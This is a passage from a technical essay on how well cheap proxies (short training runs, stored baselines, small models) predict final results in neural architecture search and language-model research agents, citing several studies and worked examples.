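|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50.0% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| B | 34.0% | 64.0% | 79.0% | 86.5% | 90.3% |

The curves cross at epoch 5, and B finishes almost three points ahead. But if at least eight candidates learn like A, B is in the worse half after one epoch, and successive halving discards it. The search's records would not show the mistake, because B's training stops before the curves cross. Repeating the one-epoch runs wouldn't help, since the scores in this example contain no random error. Moving the first cut to epoch 8 would keep B, but the schedule would then take 192 epochs, three-quarters of the compute needed to train every candidate in full.

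### Truncated runs and short schedules

An early score also depends on the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets the size of each weight update, and most training recipes lower it as the run goes on. In the common cosine schedule, the rate after a fraction *s* of the run is

$$\eta(s) = \eta_0 \, \frac{1 + \cos \pi s}{2}.$$

If a researcher stops a planned 100-epoch run at epoch 10, the learning rate is still at 98% of its starting value. The weights are moving in large steps, and accuracy usually rises noticeably once the steps shrink. A 10-epoch run with its own schedule lowers the learning rate to zero, so its final accuracy includes that rise.

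The truncated run and the short schedule use the same compute but can rank candidates differently. The truncated run penalizes a network that is unstable at high learning rates, even if it would settle well later. The short schedule lets every network settle, but after much less learning than in the full run.

Successive halving works best with truncated runs because it can continue them. Once a run's learning rate has reached zero, the run has to start again to follow a longer schedule properly. In the example above, restarting would raise the total from 48 epochs to 80.

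EcoNAS, a search method from 2020, came from a comparison of training settings that use less compute. The settings differed widely in how well they preserved the way architectures rank after full training. *Delta-Based Neural Architecture Search* (Adhikari, Timofte and Ignatov, 2026) cites EcoNAS for a rank correlation of about 0.61 between reduced-epoch and full training. In 2021, White, Zela and colleagues compared 31 ways of predicting performance, some of them based on early learning curves, and found that the best choice depended on the compute available.

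### Recipes that help only at first

The most detailed recent evidence on what does well in short runs concerns training recipes, not architectures. In *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks*, Vysyaraju, Duvvuri and colleagues (2026) tested 38 recipes that divide a network's weights into groups and multiply the base learning rate by a set number for each group. No multiplier is above 1, so every recipe slows learning in part of the network. They trained image networks from scratch for one epoch, mostly on CIFAR-10, and compared each recipe with a control that used the base rate throughout. The recipe beat the control in 18% of 738 comparisons.

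A single number accounted for much of the variation between recipes. If group *g* contains a fraction $w_g$ of the weights and has the multiplier $m_g$, the effective rate is

$$M = \Big(\sum_g w_g \, m_g^{0.35}\Big)^{1/0.35}.$$

With half the weights at the full rate and half at a tenth of it, *M* is 0.40, while the ordinary average is 0.55. Slowing one group therefore lowers *M* by more than that group's share of the weights would suggest. Picking the recipe with the highest *M*, without any training, gave an accuracy that was on average 1.1 points below the best recipe's. Picking by the ordinary average left a gap of 3.7 points. But these accuracies were measured after one epoch, so the formula predicts the proxy. The recipes that slowed the network least usually had the highest accuracy at that point.

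Slowing some layers might also have helped the networks generalize. To find out, Vysyaraju and colleagues compared changes in test accuracy with changes in training loss in 10-epoch runs. The correlation was −0.996, so the recipes helped or hurt almost entirely by changing how far training had progressed.

They also raised the base learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1. At 0.01, slowing learning across the whole network by a recipe's average amount reduced 10-epoch accuracy in all six architectures, by 2.9 points on average. At 0.1, the same slowdown improved accuracy in four of the six, and the average effect was a gain of 1.8 points. Whether the slowdown appeared to help depended on how well the base rate suited a short run.

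### The order held, but the gains did not

Vysyaraju and colleagues then tested how well one-epoch results predict those of longer runs. For each of the six architectures, they took the best, the worst and a random recipe from the one-epoch screen and trained each for ten epochs with five random seeds. The three recipes stayed in the same order for every architecture except ConvNeXt. This is a fairly easy test, since the best and worst of 38 recipes are far apart.

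The comparison with the control was less stable. The mean effect went from +1.9 points after one epoch to −2.6 after ten, and it changed sign in two architectures. In a further replication, the recipes the screen had not selected declined even more, so selecting recipes that had scored well by luck does not explain the decline.

A search that fully trains its top few candidates needs only a roughly correct ranking. But an agent loop like Autoresearch accepts any edit that beats the current script, so it relies on the kind of comparison whose result reversed here.

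Three of the architectures were also trained for 100 epochs, with the recipe compared first to the original control and then to a control with a tuned learning rate. For ConvNeXt, tuning also changed the optimizer. The table shows the recipe's accuracy minus the control's, in percentage points.

| Architecture | Early in training | After 100 epochs | After 100 epochs, tuned control |
|---|---|---|---|
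| GoogLeNet | +8.9 (epoch 1) | −0.7 | −0.19 |
| DenseNet | | −0.1 | −0.49 |
| ConvNeXt | −2.3 (epoch 10) | +3.4 | −2.37 |

GoogLeNet's large early gain disappeared. ConvNeXt's curves did cross, so a search that stopped at ten epochs would have discarded a recipe that later did better. After tuning, the differences for GoogLeNet and DenseNet were within the 1.53 points that the researchers had set in advance as negligible, and ConvNeXt's recipe did clearly worse than the tuned control.

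By epoch 100, the recipes and the original controls had almost the same training loss. The remaining differences in test accuracy followed the gap between training and test accuracy rather than training loss. This is weak evidence because it comes from only three architectures, but it fits a simple explanation that short runs mostly measure the speed of optimization and that generalization matters more as runs get longer. If so, short runs should also undervalue techniques such as dropout, which slow learning to reduce overfitting.

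Some early gains last. Vysyaraju and colleagues also compared the recipes with a control that slowed all weights by the same average amount, which isolates the effect of treating groups differently. This effect grew from 4.9 points at epoch 10 to 6.4 at epoch 100 on ConvNeXt, but fell from +0.7 to −0.9 on GoogLeNet. The ten-epoch results had the same sign in both architectures, so nobody could have predicted from them which gain would last.

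### Gains over a stored baseline

A search can save more compute by not training a control at all. Instead, it can compare its new results with the accuracy that a public collection of neural networks lists for each model. Vysyaraju and colleagues tested this practice on recipes that a language model had inserted into 25 CIFAR-100 networks. They retrained the controls for 19 of the networks.

For the four networks the search selected as successes, the retrained control scored 12.8 points above the listed accuracy. For the 13 it did not select, the difference averaged 1.4 points. When measured against the retrained control, one apparent gain of 9.0 points became a loss of 3.9 points.

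This is the optimizer's curse acting through the baseline. An apparent gain is the new score minus the listed one, so selecting the largest gains also selects listed scores that are too low. In percentage points, the best-fitting line was

$$\text{gain over retrained control} = 0.214 \times \text{gain over listed accuracy} - 1.9.$$

On the fitted line, each additional point of apparent gain corresponded to only about a fifth of a point of real gain. Because of the line's constant term, it predicts a real gain only when the apparent gain exceeds 8.9 points. Individual results were widely scattered around the line (correlation 0.43), and another collection of networks would need its own estimate.

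### Networks written by language models

In several systems from 2026, a language model writes the candidate networks, and their performance after one epoch of training determines which ones are kept. Gu, Ignatov and Timofte (2026), in *Resource-Efficient Iterative LLM-Based NAS with Feedback Memory*, ran searches of up to 2,000 rounds this way. With DeepSeek-Coder writing the networks, one-epoch accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 28% for the first working network to 69% for the best. They leave full training of the best networks to future work, so the result shows that the loop can improve the proxy, one-epoch accuracy, but its effect on accuracy after full training is unknown.

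Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte (2026), in *From Memorization to Creativity*, also retrain the language model on the high-scoring networks it generates. In the first cycle, 2% of the networks that trained reached 40% accuracy after one epoch. By the eighteenth cycle, 97% did. This retraining teaches the model to propose networks that score well on the proxy, and a later switch to a better proxy would not immediately remove that bias. Khalid and colleagues describe their score as a measure of fast initial learning and do not claim that the networks beat hand-designed ones after full training.

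Adhikari and colleagues did compare their proxy with longer training. In their system, a language model edits existing networks by writing short patches, and each edited network trains for one epoch. Three language models each wrote 1,100 patches for networks on six image datasets. The researchers then trained 20 top-scoring networks from each language model for 50 epochs, and 43 of these 60 runs finished.

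| Language model | Finished runs | Datasets in the top 20 | Spearman's rho, 1 vs. 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 16 | 10 faces, 9 handwritten digits, 1 street numbers | 0.926 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 15 | 17 handwritten digits, 3 faces | 0.635 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 12 | 20 handwritten digits | 0.495 |

The 0.926 is less impressive than it looks because it mixes datasets. Networks for handwritten digits, which are easy, score near 99% after full training, while the networks for faces score lower. If 16 networks were split evenly between an easy and a hard dataset, and every network on the easy one scored higher both early and late, rho would average 0.75 even if the proxy ranked the networks at random within each dataset. This part of the correlation is useless for a search, which only compares networks for the same dataset. The observed value is higher than 0.75, so the proxy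 probably also ranked networks correctly within datasets to some extent.

The DeepSeek result has the opposite problem, an extreme restriction of range. All 12 finished networks were digit classifiers with final accuracies between 98.7% and 99.3%. On 10,000 test images, sampling error alone has a standard deviation of about 0.1 points at that level. With only 12 networks, a rho of 0.495 is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Even choosing the worst of these networks would lose only 0.6 points of accuracy. Neither result measures how well one epoch ranks good networks on a single hard dataset, which is what a search depends on.

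### A signal-to-noise formula

*Convergence Theory for Iterative LLM-Based Neural Architecture Search* (Adhikari, Timofte and Ignatov, 2026) treats these loops as a version of the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples candidates, keeps those above a threshold and refits the sampler to them. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the average quality of the samples does not fall from one cycle to the next, apart from sampling error.

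Quality in this theorem means one-epoch accuracy, so the guarantee applies to the proxy and would still hold if accuracy after full training were falling. The theorem also assumes that the language model learns from its accepted networks, but in the experiment used to illustrate it, the model learned only from a fixed collection, and accepted networks served only as starting points for new patches.

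A separate result concerns how far to trust the proxy. Let $\sigma^2_{\text{arch}}$ be the variance of the candidates' fully trained accuracies, and $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ the variance of the difference between full and one-epoch accuracy. Their ratio is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). If the proxy equals the target plus an independent normal error, the linear correlation between them is

$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 1/\text{SNR}}},$$

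and rho follows from *r* as in the normal model of selection. With equal signal and noise, *r* is 0.71 and rho is 0.69. When the candidates are nearly equal in quality, SNR approaches zero and so does rho. The next table applies the formula to the 50-epoch experiment.

| Language model | SNR | Predicted rho | Observed rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.330 | 0.48 | 0.926 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.011 | 0.10 | 0.635 |
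| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 0.011 | 0.10 | 0.495 |

The formula correctly gives Mistral the highest correlation, but all three predictions are far too low. It cannot distinguish Qwen from DeepSeek, whose SNR is the same to three decimals. Adhikari and colleagues attribute the error for Qwen to accuracies bunching up just below 100%, and the error for DeepSeek to the small sample and departures from a normal distribution.

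A more general problem is that the formula treats all catching up by weaker networks as noise. Suppose three networks score 95%, 85% and 75% after one epoch and 99%, 98% and 97% after full training. The proxy ranks them perfectly, but they gain 4, 13 and 22 points, and these gains vary far more than the final accuracies. SNR is therefore about 0.012, and the formula predicts a rho of 0.11. Weaker networks often have more room to improve, so early scores are more spread out than final ones but still in the right order. In the Mistral group, for example, accuracy ranged from 73% to 98% after one epoch and from 86% to 99.5% after 50.

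The formula also requires fully trained accuracies, and anyone who has those can compute the rank correlation directly.

### What five minutes rewards

Autoresearch limits time instead of epochs, so its score also rewards speed. An edit can win by processing more tokens in the five minutes or by learning more from each, and both kinds of gain can fade with longer training, as a simple learning curve shows. Suppose the score after *t* minutes is

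$$\text{val\_bpb}(t) = E + 0.3\left(\frac{t}{5}\right)^{-0.3},$$

where *E* is the score the model would approach with unlimited training. An edit that makes training 10% faster lowers the score by 0.0085 after five minutes but by only 0.0021 after 500. An edit that lets the model learn as much from ten tokens as it used to learn from eleven has exactly the same effect.

If the faster model is also slightly less capable, so that *E* rises by 0.004, the edit is still ahead by 0.0045 after five minutes. But it breaks even after about an hour and is behind by 0.0019 after 500 minutes. Only an edit that lowers *E* keeps its full advantage as training gets longer.

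*Large Discovery Models* lists the main changes that its search system kept under the five-minute limit, with the measured effect of each. The last column of the table is an inference from the learning-curve example and the layerwise study, and longer runs could prove it wrong.

| Change | How it helps in five minutes | Reduction in val_bpb | Likely effect of longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for short token sequences | stores local patterns with almost no computation | 0.0275 | shrinks as the network learns the same patterns |
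| Normalized attention inputs | steadier steps, more learning per step | 0.0137 | unclear, since stability may matter more in long runs |
| Narrower model (width 768 to 640) | cheaper steps, so more of them | 0.0109 | shrinks and may reverse |
| Attention to nearby text only, with capped scores | more tokens per second | 0.0108 | shrinks and may reverse |
| Squared ReLU | richer processing of each token | 0.0087 | may last |
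| Value embeddings | extra information per token at little cost | 0.0079 | may last |
| Muon optimizer | more learning per token | 0.0048 | shrinks, probably without reversing |

The effects overlap, so they add up to more than the run's total improvement.

Another experiment in the same paper shows how closely the winning design can depend on the time limit. An agent ran 875 experiments without the paper's search system, using only its own notes and reflections. It first improved the score to 1.010 by making the model deeper and wider. Adding a memory for short token sequences, along with related changes, brought the score to 0.991. The next large gain came from narrowing the main network to a width of 512, which let it train on more text within the time limit and lowered the score to 0.959. Widths above and below 512 did worse. With an hour per run, the best width would presumably be larger.

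Results also depend on the GPU. The paper's search system reached 0.902 on a B200, compared with 0.934 on the slower H100. These were separate searches, so the hardware may not explain the whole difference.

Learning-rate changes are especially suspect. The agent in the 875-experiment run tuned the final learning rate and the length of the decay phase, so each run completed a short schedule instead of stopping partway through a long one. Settings that work well in a five-minute run may not work well in a five-hour one. In the layerwise study, the gains that disappeared with longer training or a tuned control were those from changing the learning rate.

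Selection noise is a smaller worry for the changes in the table. The agent repeated runs of the same script and estimated the noise at 0.0003 to 0.0005, about a tenth of the smallest effect listed, so the gains are probably real for five-minute runs. How they change with training time is still unknown. To measure this, the first and last scripts of a search could each be run for 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 minutes, with a complete learning-rate schedule for each run. That would take just over five hours on one GPU, which is less than a night of searching.

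## The search space and the baseline

A search can return a good candidate even if its proxy is useless. If the designers of the search space have left out nearly everything bad, a random choice will do well, and so will whatever the search picks. The search method then gets credit for a result that comes from the design of the space. To measure what a search contributes, researchers need a baseline that draws from the same space and trains its candidates in the same way.

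### Searched and random architectures

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, made this comparison for eight published methods on five image datasets. For each method and dataset, they ran the search eight times, drew eight random architectures from the same space, and trained all sixteen with the same recipe. If $\text{Acc}_m$ is the average accuracy of the searched architectures and $\text{Acc}_r$ that of the random ones, the relative improvement is

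$$RI = 100 \times \frac{\text{Acc}_m - \text{Acc}_r}{\text{Acc}_r}.$$

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Average of five datasets | Worst dataset | Best dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSGANET | −0.48 | 0.96 | −0.48 | 2.00 |
| PDARTS | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| StacNAS | 0.43 | 0.71 | −0.16 | 2.87 |
| MANAS | 0.18 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 1.48 |
| DARTS | 0.32 | 0.15 | −0.13 | 0.32 |
| ENAS | 0.01 | −0.43 | −3.44 | 0.67 |
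| NAO | 0.44 | −0.66 | −2.05 | 0.44 |
| CNAS | 0.74 | −0.87 | −2.48 | 0.74 |

Over all 40 combinations, the average improvement is 0.14%, and in 13 of them the searched architectures did worse than the random ones. CNAS had the largest gain on CIFAR-10 but the worst average overall, perhaps because researchers had tuned most of these methods on CIFAR-10. The average random architecture is also a weak baseline, because random search would try several architectures and keep the best.

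Search can gain little in the DARTS space. Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random architectures from it. The architectures' accuracies averaged 97.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%. By the selection formula, choosing among 1,000 candidates with a proxy whose correlation is 0.5 would gain about 0.37 points. Even a deliberately poor set of operations lowered the accuracies by only 0.18 points, so most of an architecture's quality comes from the structure that people fixed in advance.

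The training recipe mattered much more. Yang and colleagues trained eight random architectures with ten recipes, ranging from plain training for 600 epochs to 1,500 epochs with stronger data augmentation, wider layers and other additions. Accuracy differed by over 3 points between the simplest and most elaborate recipes, while the largest gain from any search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. With the best recipe, one of the random architectures reached 98.15%, within 0.25 points of the best published result. A paper that introduced a new search method together with a better recipe could report a large gain even if the search contributed nothing.

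Luck also affects the rankings in such a narrow space. When Yang and colleagues trained 32 architectures twice with different random seeds, Kendall's tau between the two rankings was only 0.48. In the normal model, this means the seed accounts for about a third of the variance in accuracy. Even a perfect proxy would then reach a tau of only about 0.62 against results from single training runs, so some of the low correlations reported for this space are due to noise in the measured accuracies.

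### Random search with comparable compute

*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) kept the proxies but sampled architectures at random instead of guiding the search. One of its methods stops training weak architectures early, as in successive halving. The other scores thousands of architectures with a supernet and fully trains the best. The paper compared both methods with DARTS on image classification and language modeling. The language modeling score was perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next word (lower is better).

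| Method | Perplexity | CIFAR-10 test error |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, as the DARTS paper reported it | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85% |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78% |

Most of DARTS's apparent lead over random search came from a weak baseline. The earlier random search tried 8 architectures for language modeling and 24 for images, while random search with early stopping evaluated more than 300 and 700, respectively, with about as much compute as DARTS used. DARTS probably kept a small lead on images, since random search with shared weights averaged 2.92% error over six repeats. In language modeling, a second run of that method got a worse perplexity of 56.5, so the difference from DARTS is within the noise.

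The random baseline needed tuning too. With DARTS's training settings, the architectures that random search found had an average error of 3.45%. After Li and Talwalkar adjusted the supernet's training and size, the average fell to 3.03%.

Not every space is so forgiving. Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent*, list results for NAS-Bench-201, where random search over 500 architectures averages 71.0% on CIFAR-100 and the best architecture reaches 73.5%. DARTS averages 15.6%. The same method returns networks with about 97% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in its original space, where a random choice would do nearly as well. On NAS-Bench-201 its choice on CIFAR-10 scores 54.3%. The original space had hidden how badly the proxy could fail. (Later variants of DARTS in the same list do find the best architecture.)

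### Why a proxy's merit depends on the space

Some search spaces vary a network's wiring (which operations it uses and how they connect), while others vary its size. Ning and colleagues found that the activation-overlap score ranks networks better than synflow when the wiring varies, but worse when the size varies.

A toy model shows how changing the search space can reverse the sign of a proxy's correlation with its target. Suppose the target is $w + s$, where $w$ is the quality of the wiring and $s$ is the benefit of size. The proxy rewards good wiring but penalizes size. It equals $w - s/2$ plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5.

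| Space | Spread of *w* | Spread of *s* | Correlation of proxy and target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varies mostly wiring | 1 | 0.2 | 0.86 |
| Varies both | 1 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Varies mostly size | 0.2 | 1 | −0.61 |

The proxy's formula is the same in every row. Someone who validated it in a wiring space would consider it excellent, but would then get bad networks by using it to search over sizes. MeCo's reversal between NAS-Bench-201 and the size-only space is about this large.

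How well supernets rank architectures also depends on the search space. Their bias toward 3×3 convolutions made their rankings worse on NAS-Bench-201 but better on NAS-Bench-101, where Zhang and colleagues found that architectures with that operation really were good. Supernets also ranked architectures better in spaces where larger models tended to be more accurate. A proxy's correlation in one space therefore can't be carried over to another without a new test.

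### The space that an agent searches

An agent that edits code could in principle write any program, but in practice its search space is the much smaller set of programs that its language model tends to propose. Yoshimura and colleagues argue that these proposals lean toward patterns in the model's training data. They got better architectures when an algorithm chose the general direction of each change and the language model only filled in the details.

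Two other studies measured what agents try. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) gave six agents 18 machine-learning research tasks and had an annotator classify a random sample of their edits. For every agent, most edits changed the training recipe, such as the loss, the optimizer or the learning-rate schedule. In the autoresearch comparison by Ferreira and colleagues, an agent that could change only the script's 14 numerical and categorical settings varied them very little. Across its trials, the standard deviation of each numerical setting averaged 3.5% of that setting's range, compared with 27% for random search. The agent also ended with a worse score than random search.

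In NAS, a better training recipe could be mistaken for a better architecture. But an agent is allowed to edit the recipe, so improving it is a legitimate result, though perhaps one that any tuning program would have found.

Li (not the co-author of the random-search study) asked whether agents do more than tune. The experiments trained models to detect collisions in dashcam videos. Each model paired a backbone, a pretrained network that turns video into features, with an encoder that combines those features over time. Li grouped 838 experiments by backbone and encoder and measured how much of the variance in validation score lay between the groups.

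| Experiments | Choice examined | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 838, unequal groups | backbone and encoder | 94% |
| 110, ten from each group | backbone and encoder | 50% |
| 2,039, all with the V-JEPA 2 backbone | encoder | 3.5% |
| 31 random ones on a second collision dataset | backbone and encoder | 75% |

The balanced sample shows that the 94% depends heavily on which experiments the agents happened to run. The 75% is also weaker than it looks, because the reported test statistics imply that random numbers would give about 50% with so few experiments and so many combinations. The backbone still has a clear effect. V-JEPA 2, which learned from video, did much better than backbones trained on still images.

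Once an agent has chosen V-JEPA 2, nearly all the remaining variance comes from hyperparameters, smaller design choices and noise. Automatic hyperparameter sweeps made up 7.6% of the experiments but 13% of the top 100. So architecture explains most of the difference between good and bad experiments, but much less of the difference among the good ones.

The search space was also smaller than the agents could tell. Until Li fixed two bugs, the code ignored the settings for the loss function and for one method of pooling features, so for much of the 27 days the agents were varying options that had no effect.

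As a baseline, Li trained 172 random configurations from the same space. After 50 experiments, the best random configuration scored 0.965 and the agents' best scored 0.985. Li's headline score for the best configuration is 0.9245, so these figures must come from a different measurement, and only the gap between them is informative. The most important choice, the V-JEPA 2 backbone, was easy to find by chance. Li lists six backbones, so random sampling would try V-JEPA 2 about once in six experiments, while the agents first proposed it after about ten days. If the agents added it to the list, that was their main contribution, and the random baseline used it without having to discover it.

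### When keep-or-discard search works

Zou and colleagues compared ways of searching while holding almost everything else fixed. All six agents used the same language model, GPT-5.4, the same code editor and 100 experiments per run, with three runs per task. The agents saw only validation scores, and the benchmark tested the code with the best validation score once at the end. Zou and colleagues measured the improvement in test score as a fraction of the range between the worst and best possible scores.

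Autoresearch averaged 0.192. The AI Scientist v2, a much more complex agent that explores a tree of alternatives, averaged 0.193. The other four scored between 0.132 and 0.178.

Zou and colleagues then divided the tasks by how easily edits led to improvements, and added their own agent, AdaptiveSearch. It starts exactly like autoresearch and, when progress stalls, branches from several of its best earlier versions.

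| Agent | Nine tasks with frequent gains | Nine tasks with rare gains |
|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | 0.349 (first of seven) | 0.035 (sixth) |
| AdaptiveSearch | 0.345 (second) | 0.071 (first) |

The explanation is plausible. A keep-or-discard loop can collect many small edits one after another if each one helps. But if two changes only help together, the loop discards the first before it can try the second.

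But the evidence for it is preliminary. Zou and colleagues divided the tasks after the experiments, based on the improvements that these same agents had found. AdaptiveSearch averaged 0.208 over all tasks, 0.015 higher than the AI Scientist v2. The AI Scientist's results varied so much on one task, continual learning, that this task alone contributes a standard error of about 0.011 to the system's average.

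### Does a wider space make a proxy better or worse?

An agent that can edit anything has a wider search space than a NAS program. This could improve a proxy, because larger differences between candidates are easier to measure, or make it worse, because a wider space contains more candidates that score well for the wrong reasons.

Widening the search space can raise the correlation between proxy and target and still lead the proxy to select a worse candidate. Suppose that in a narrow space the target and the proxy's error each have a standard deviation of 1, which gives a correlation of 0.71. In a wider space, the target's standard deviation is 3 and the error is unchanged, which raises the correlation to 0.95. If one candidate in a thousand in the wider space exploits the proxy, with a proxy score of 15 and a target value of −5, the correlation over the whole space is still 0.93.

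A search over 1,000 candidates has a 63% chance of finding at least one such exploit, which then almost always wins. The winner's average target value falls from about 2.3 in the narrow space to about 0.2 in the wide one, where it would have been 9.2 without exploits. A researcher who checked the proxy on 100 random candidates would most likely see no exploit.

Some evidence supports the first prediction. When Zhang and colleagues restricted NAS-Bench-101 to its best architectures, the supernet's correlation and its advantage over random search both fell. The agents in FML-bench show a similar pattern. On tasks with frequent gains, autoresearch's validation and test improvements differed by 0.044 on average, about an eighth of its test improvement. On tasks with rare gains, the difference was smaller, at 0.023, but it was about two-thirds of the test improvement.

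The best evidence for the second prediction comes from NAS. Supernet correlations on NAS-Bench-201 rose again among the very best architectures, probably because few of them contained the overrated convolutions. DARTS selected random noise when its search space included it. FML-bench can't test this prediction for agents because it locks the evaluation files.

Widening the search space is safer when the score is the target itself. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, had language models write programs that search for better mathematical bounds, which a computer can check exactly. For one inequality, all their methods improved the known bound only from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem to let the programs search a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482, a gain about twenty times as large.

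### Gains over an untuned start

An agent's improvement is usually the difference between its final score and the score of the code it was given. If nobody had tuned that code, much of the gain may come from ordinary tuning. Ferreira and colleagues tested this most directly, giving each method 24 hours of training time on the autoresearch task, from a starting score of about 0.991. Language models' thinking time did not count toward the limit.

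| Method | What it could change | Final val_bpb | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 0.001 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 0.004 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | any code in the script | 0.9814 | 0.010 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | any code in the script | 0.9770 | 0.014 |
| TPE, a classical optimizer | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 0.014 |
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 0.017 |

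Random search achieved about a quarter of the improvement of the best code-editing agent. TPE, which samples settings similar to those in good trials, matched the agent's improvement without changing any other code. The agent may have improved the script in ways that TPE did not, but its score alone is no evidence that it did.

Centaur, which combines the two approaches, got the best result. It uses CMA-ES, a classical optimizer that keeps a running estimate of where good settings lie, but in 30% of trials a language model replaces the optimizer's proposal with its own. The language model receives the optimizer's estimate and recent results. When a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, made 80% of the proposals, the score was 0.9902, barely better than the starting score.

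Different controls rule out different explanations for an agent's gain:

- **Random search** over the same settings measures what comes from simply trying many things.
- **Classical hyperparameter optimization** with the same compute measures what systematic tuning would achieve. Only a gain beyond this is evidence that the agent's ideas helped.
- **An equally tuned baseline** tests a particular idea. The researcher tunes the original code and the edited code with the same effort and compares the results. Gains from the layerwise learning-rate recipes disappeared in such a test.
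- **Independent samples from the same language model** show whether the agent's loop adds anything to what the model already knows.

Gideoni and colleagues used the last of these controls on nine mathematical problems, with $20 of model use per problem. They asked a language model for many separate programs and kept the best. On four of the nine problems, this matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, a system that evolves programs over hundreds of generations. A slightly more complex version, which showed the model some of its earlier programs without favoring the good ones, matched or beat it on six. They ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so the exact counts are uncertain. Prompts also affect such comparisons. On a circle-packing problem, ShinkaEvolve found the best known result in all three runs with expert hints in its prompt, but in only one of three without them.

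Some agent gains are too large to attribute to tuning. The search system in *Large Discovery Models* improved val_bpb about five times as much as TPE did, although on a different GPU. No choice of the 14 settings could have produced its largest single gain, which came from the memory for short token sequences.

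## Findings from small models tested on larger ones

A change can beat a well-tuned baseline on a small model and still be useless on a large one. Agents usually experiment on small models because the runs take less compute, but the goal is often to improve larger ones. Studies run by people have found that how options rank on small models predicts fairly well how they rank on larger ones, but that the gains often shrink as models grow. Researchers have retested only a handful of agents' discoveries on larger models. Most kept some of their advantage, and one lost nearly all of it.

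### How a ranking can change with size

As a language model grows, its loss usually falls along a curve of the form

$$L(N) = E + \frac{A}{N^a},$$

where *N* is the number of parameters. *E* is the loss that an unlimited model would approach, *A* sets how much a small model loses compared with that floor, and *a* sets how quickly the difference shrinks. Suppose that two designs follow these curves, with *N* in millions:

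$$\text{X: } 1.85 + \frac{4}{N^{0.25}} \qquad\qquad \text{Y: } 1.80 + \frac{4.2}{N^{0.25}}$$

| Parameters | Loss of X | Loss of Y | Better design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 3.850 | 3.900 | X |
| 81 million | 3.183 | 3.200 | X |
| 256 million | 2.850 | 2.850 | tie |
| 1.3 billion | 2.517 | 2.500 | Y |
| 4.1 billion | 2.350 | 2.325 | Y |

X leads at small sizes because its *A* is lower, and Y leads at large sizes because its *E* is lower. Setting the two losses equal gives the crossing point:

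$$N^* = \left(\frac{A_Y - A_X}{E_X - E_Y}\right)^{1/a} = \left(\frac{0.2}{0.05}\right)^4 = 256.$$

The point where the curves cross is hard to predict from small runs. If Y's floor were 1.81 instead of 1.80, Y's loss at 16 million parameters would rise by only 0.01, but the crossing would move to 625 million parameters.

A design's lead can shrink as models grow even if its advantage isn't fading. Suppose a design Z has the same *E* and *a* as X, but its *A* is 5% lower. Z's lead over X shrinks as the models grow because the term $A/N^a$ shrinks, but at every size Z does as well as an X model with 23% more parameters. A better measure is therefore how much extra size, data or compute the baseline would need to catch up. If that amount falls as models grow, the advantage is really fading.

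### Optimizers whose advantage fades

*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures at a range of sizes and found that the best one could change with scale.

The most careful recent measurements are of optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW, the standard choice for language models, with ten alternatives at four sizes from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They measured each alternative's speed-up as

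$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{\text{tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss}}{\text{tokens the other optimizer needs}}.$$

They tuned every optimizer separately to make the comparison fair. They varied one setting at a time, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated until no change lowered it by that much. For the largest models, they predicted the best settings from the results on smaller models.

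The fastest alternatives to AdamW, including Muon, multiply gradients by matrices instead of scaling each weight's gradient separately. They were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 130 million parameters, about 1.3 times at the next two sizes and about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At the largest size, their lower loss no longer led to better benchmark results. After 193 billion tokens of training, the AdamW model averaged 67.15% on ten benchmarks and the Muon model 66.98%.

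A curve that Wen and colleagues fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. They measured the shrinking speed-up, but they did not train models large enough to test the predicted reversal, and the developers of Kimi K2, a production model, chose a variant of Muon.

Training on more data had a different effect from making the model larger. At a fixed model size, the speed-up from matrix-based optimizers grew with the amount of data. Muon was the best of them in short training runs, but Soap and Kron overtook it when the models trained on eight times the usual amount of data. A good result in a longer run therefore doesn't show that a change will also work on a larger model.

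Earlier papers overstated many of their speed-ups, even for small models. Several claimed that their optimizers were twice as fast as an AdamW baseline that used a widely copied recipe. Wen and colleagues made that baseline up to twice as fast for a 100-million-parameter model just by tuning its learning rate.

### How often small runs pick the better dataset

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how well small models predict which training data is best for a larger one. They trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds each. They wanted to predict the 1-billion-parameter models' average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. For each of the 300 pairs of datasets, they checked whether results from the smaller models correctly predicted which dataset did better at the largest size.

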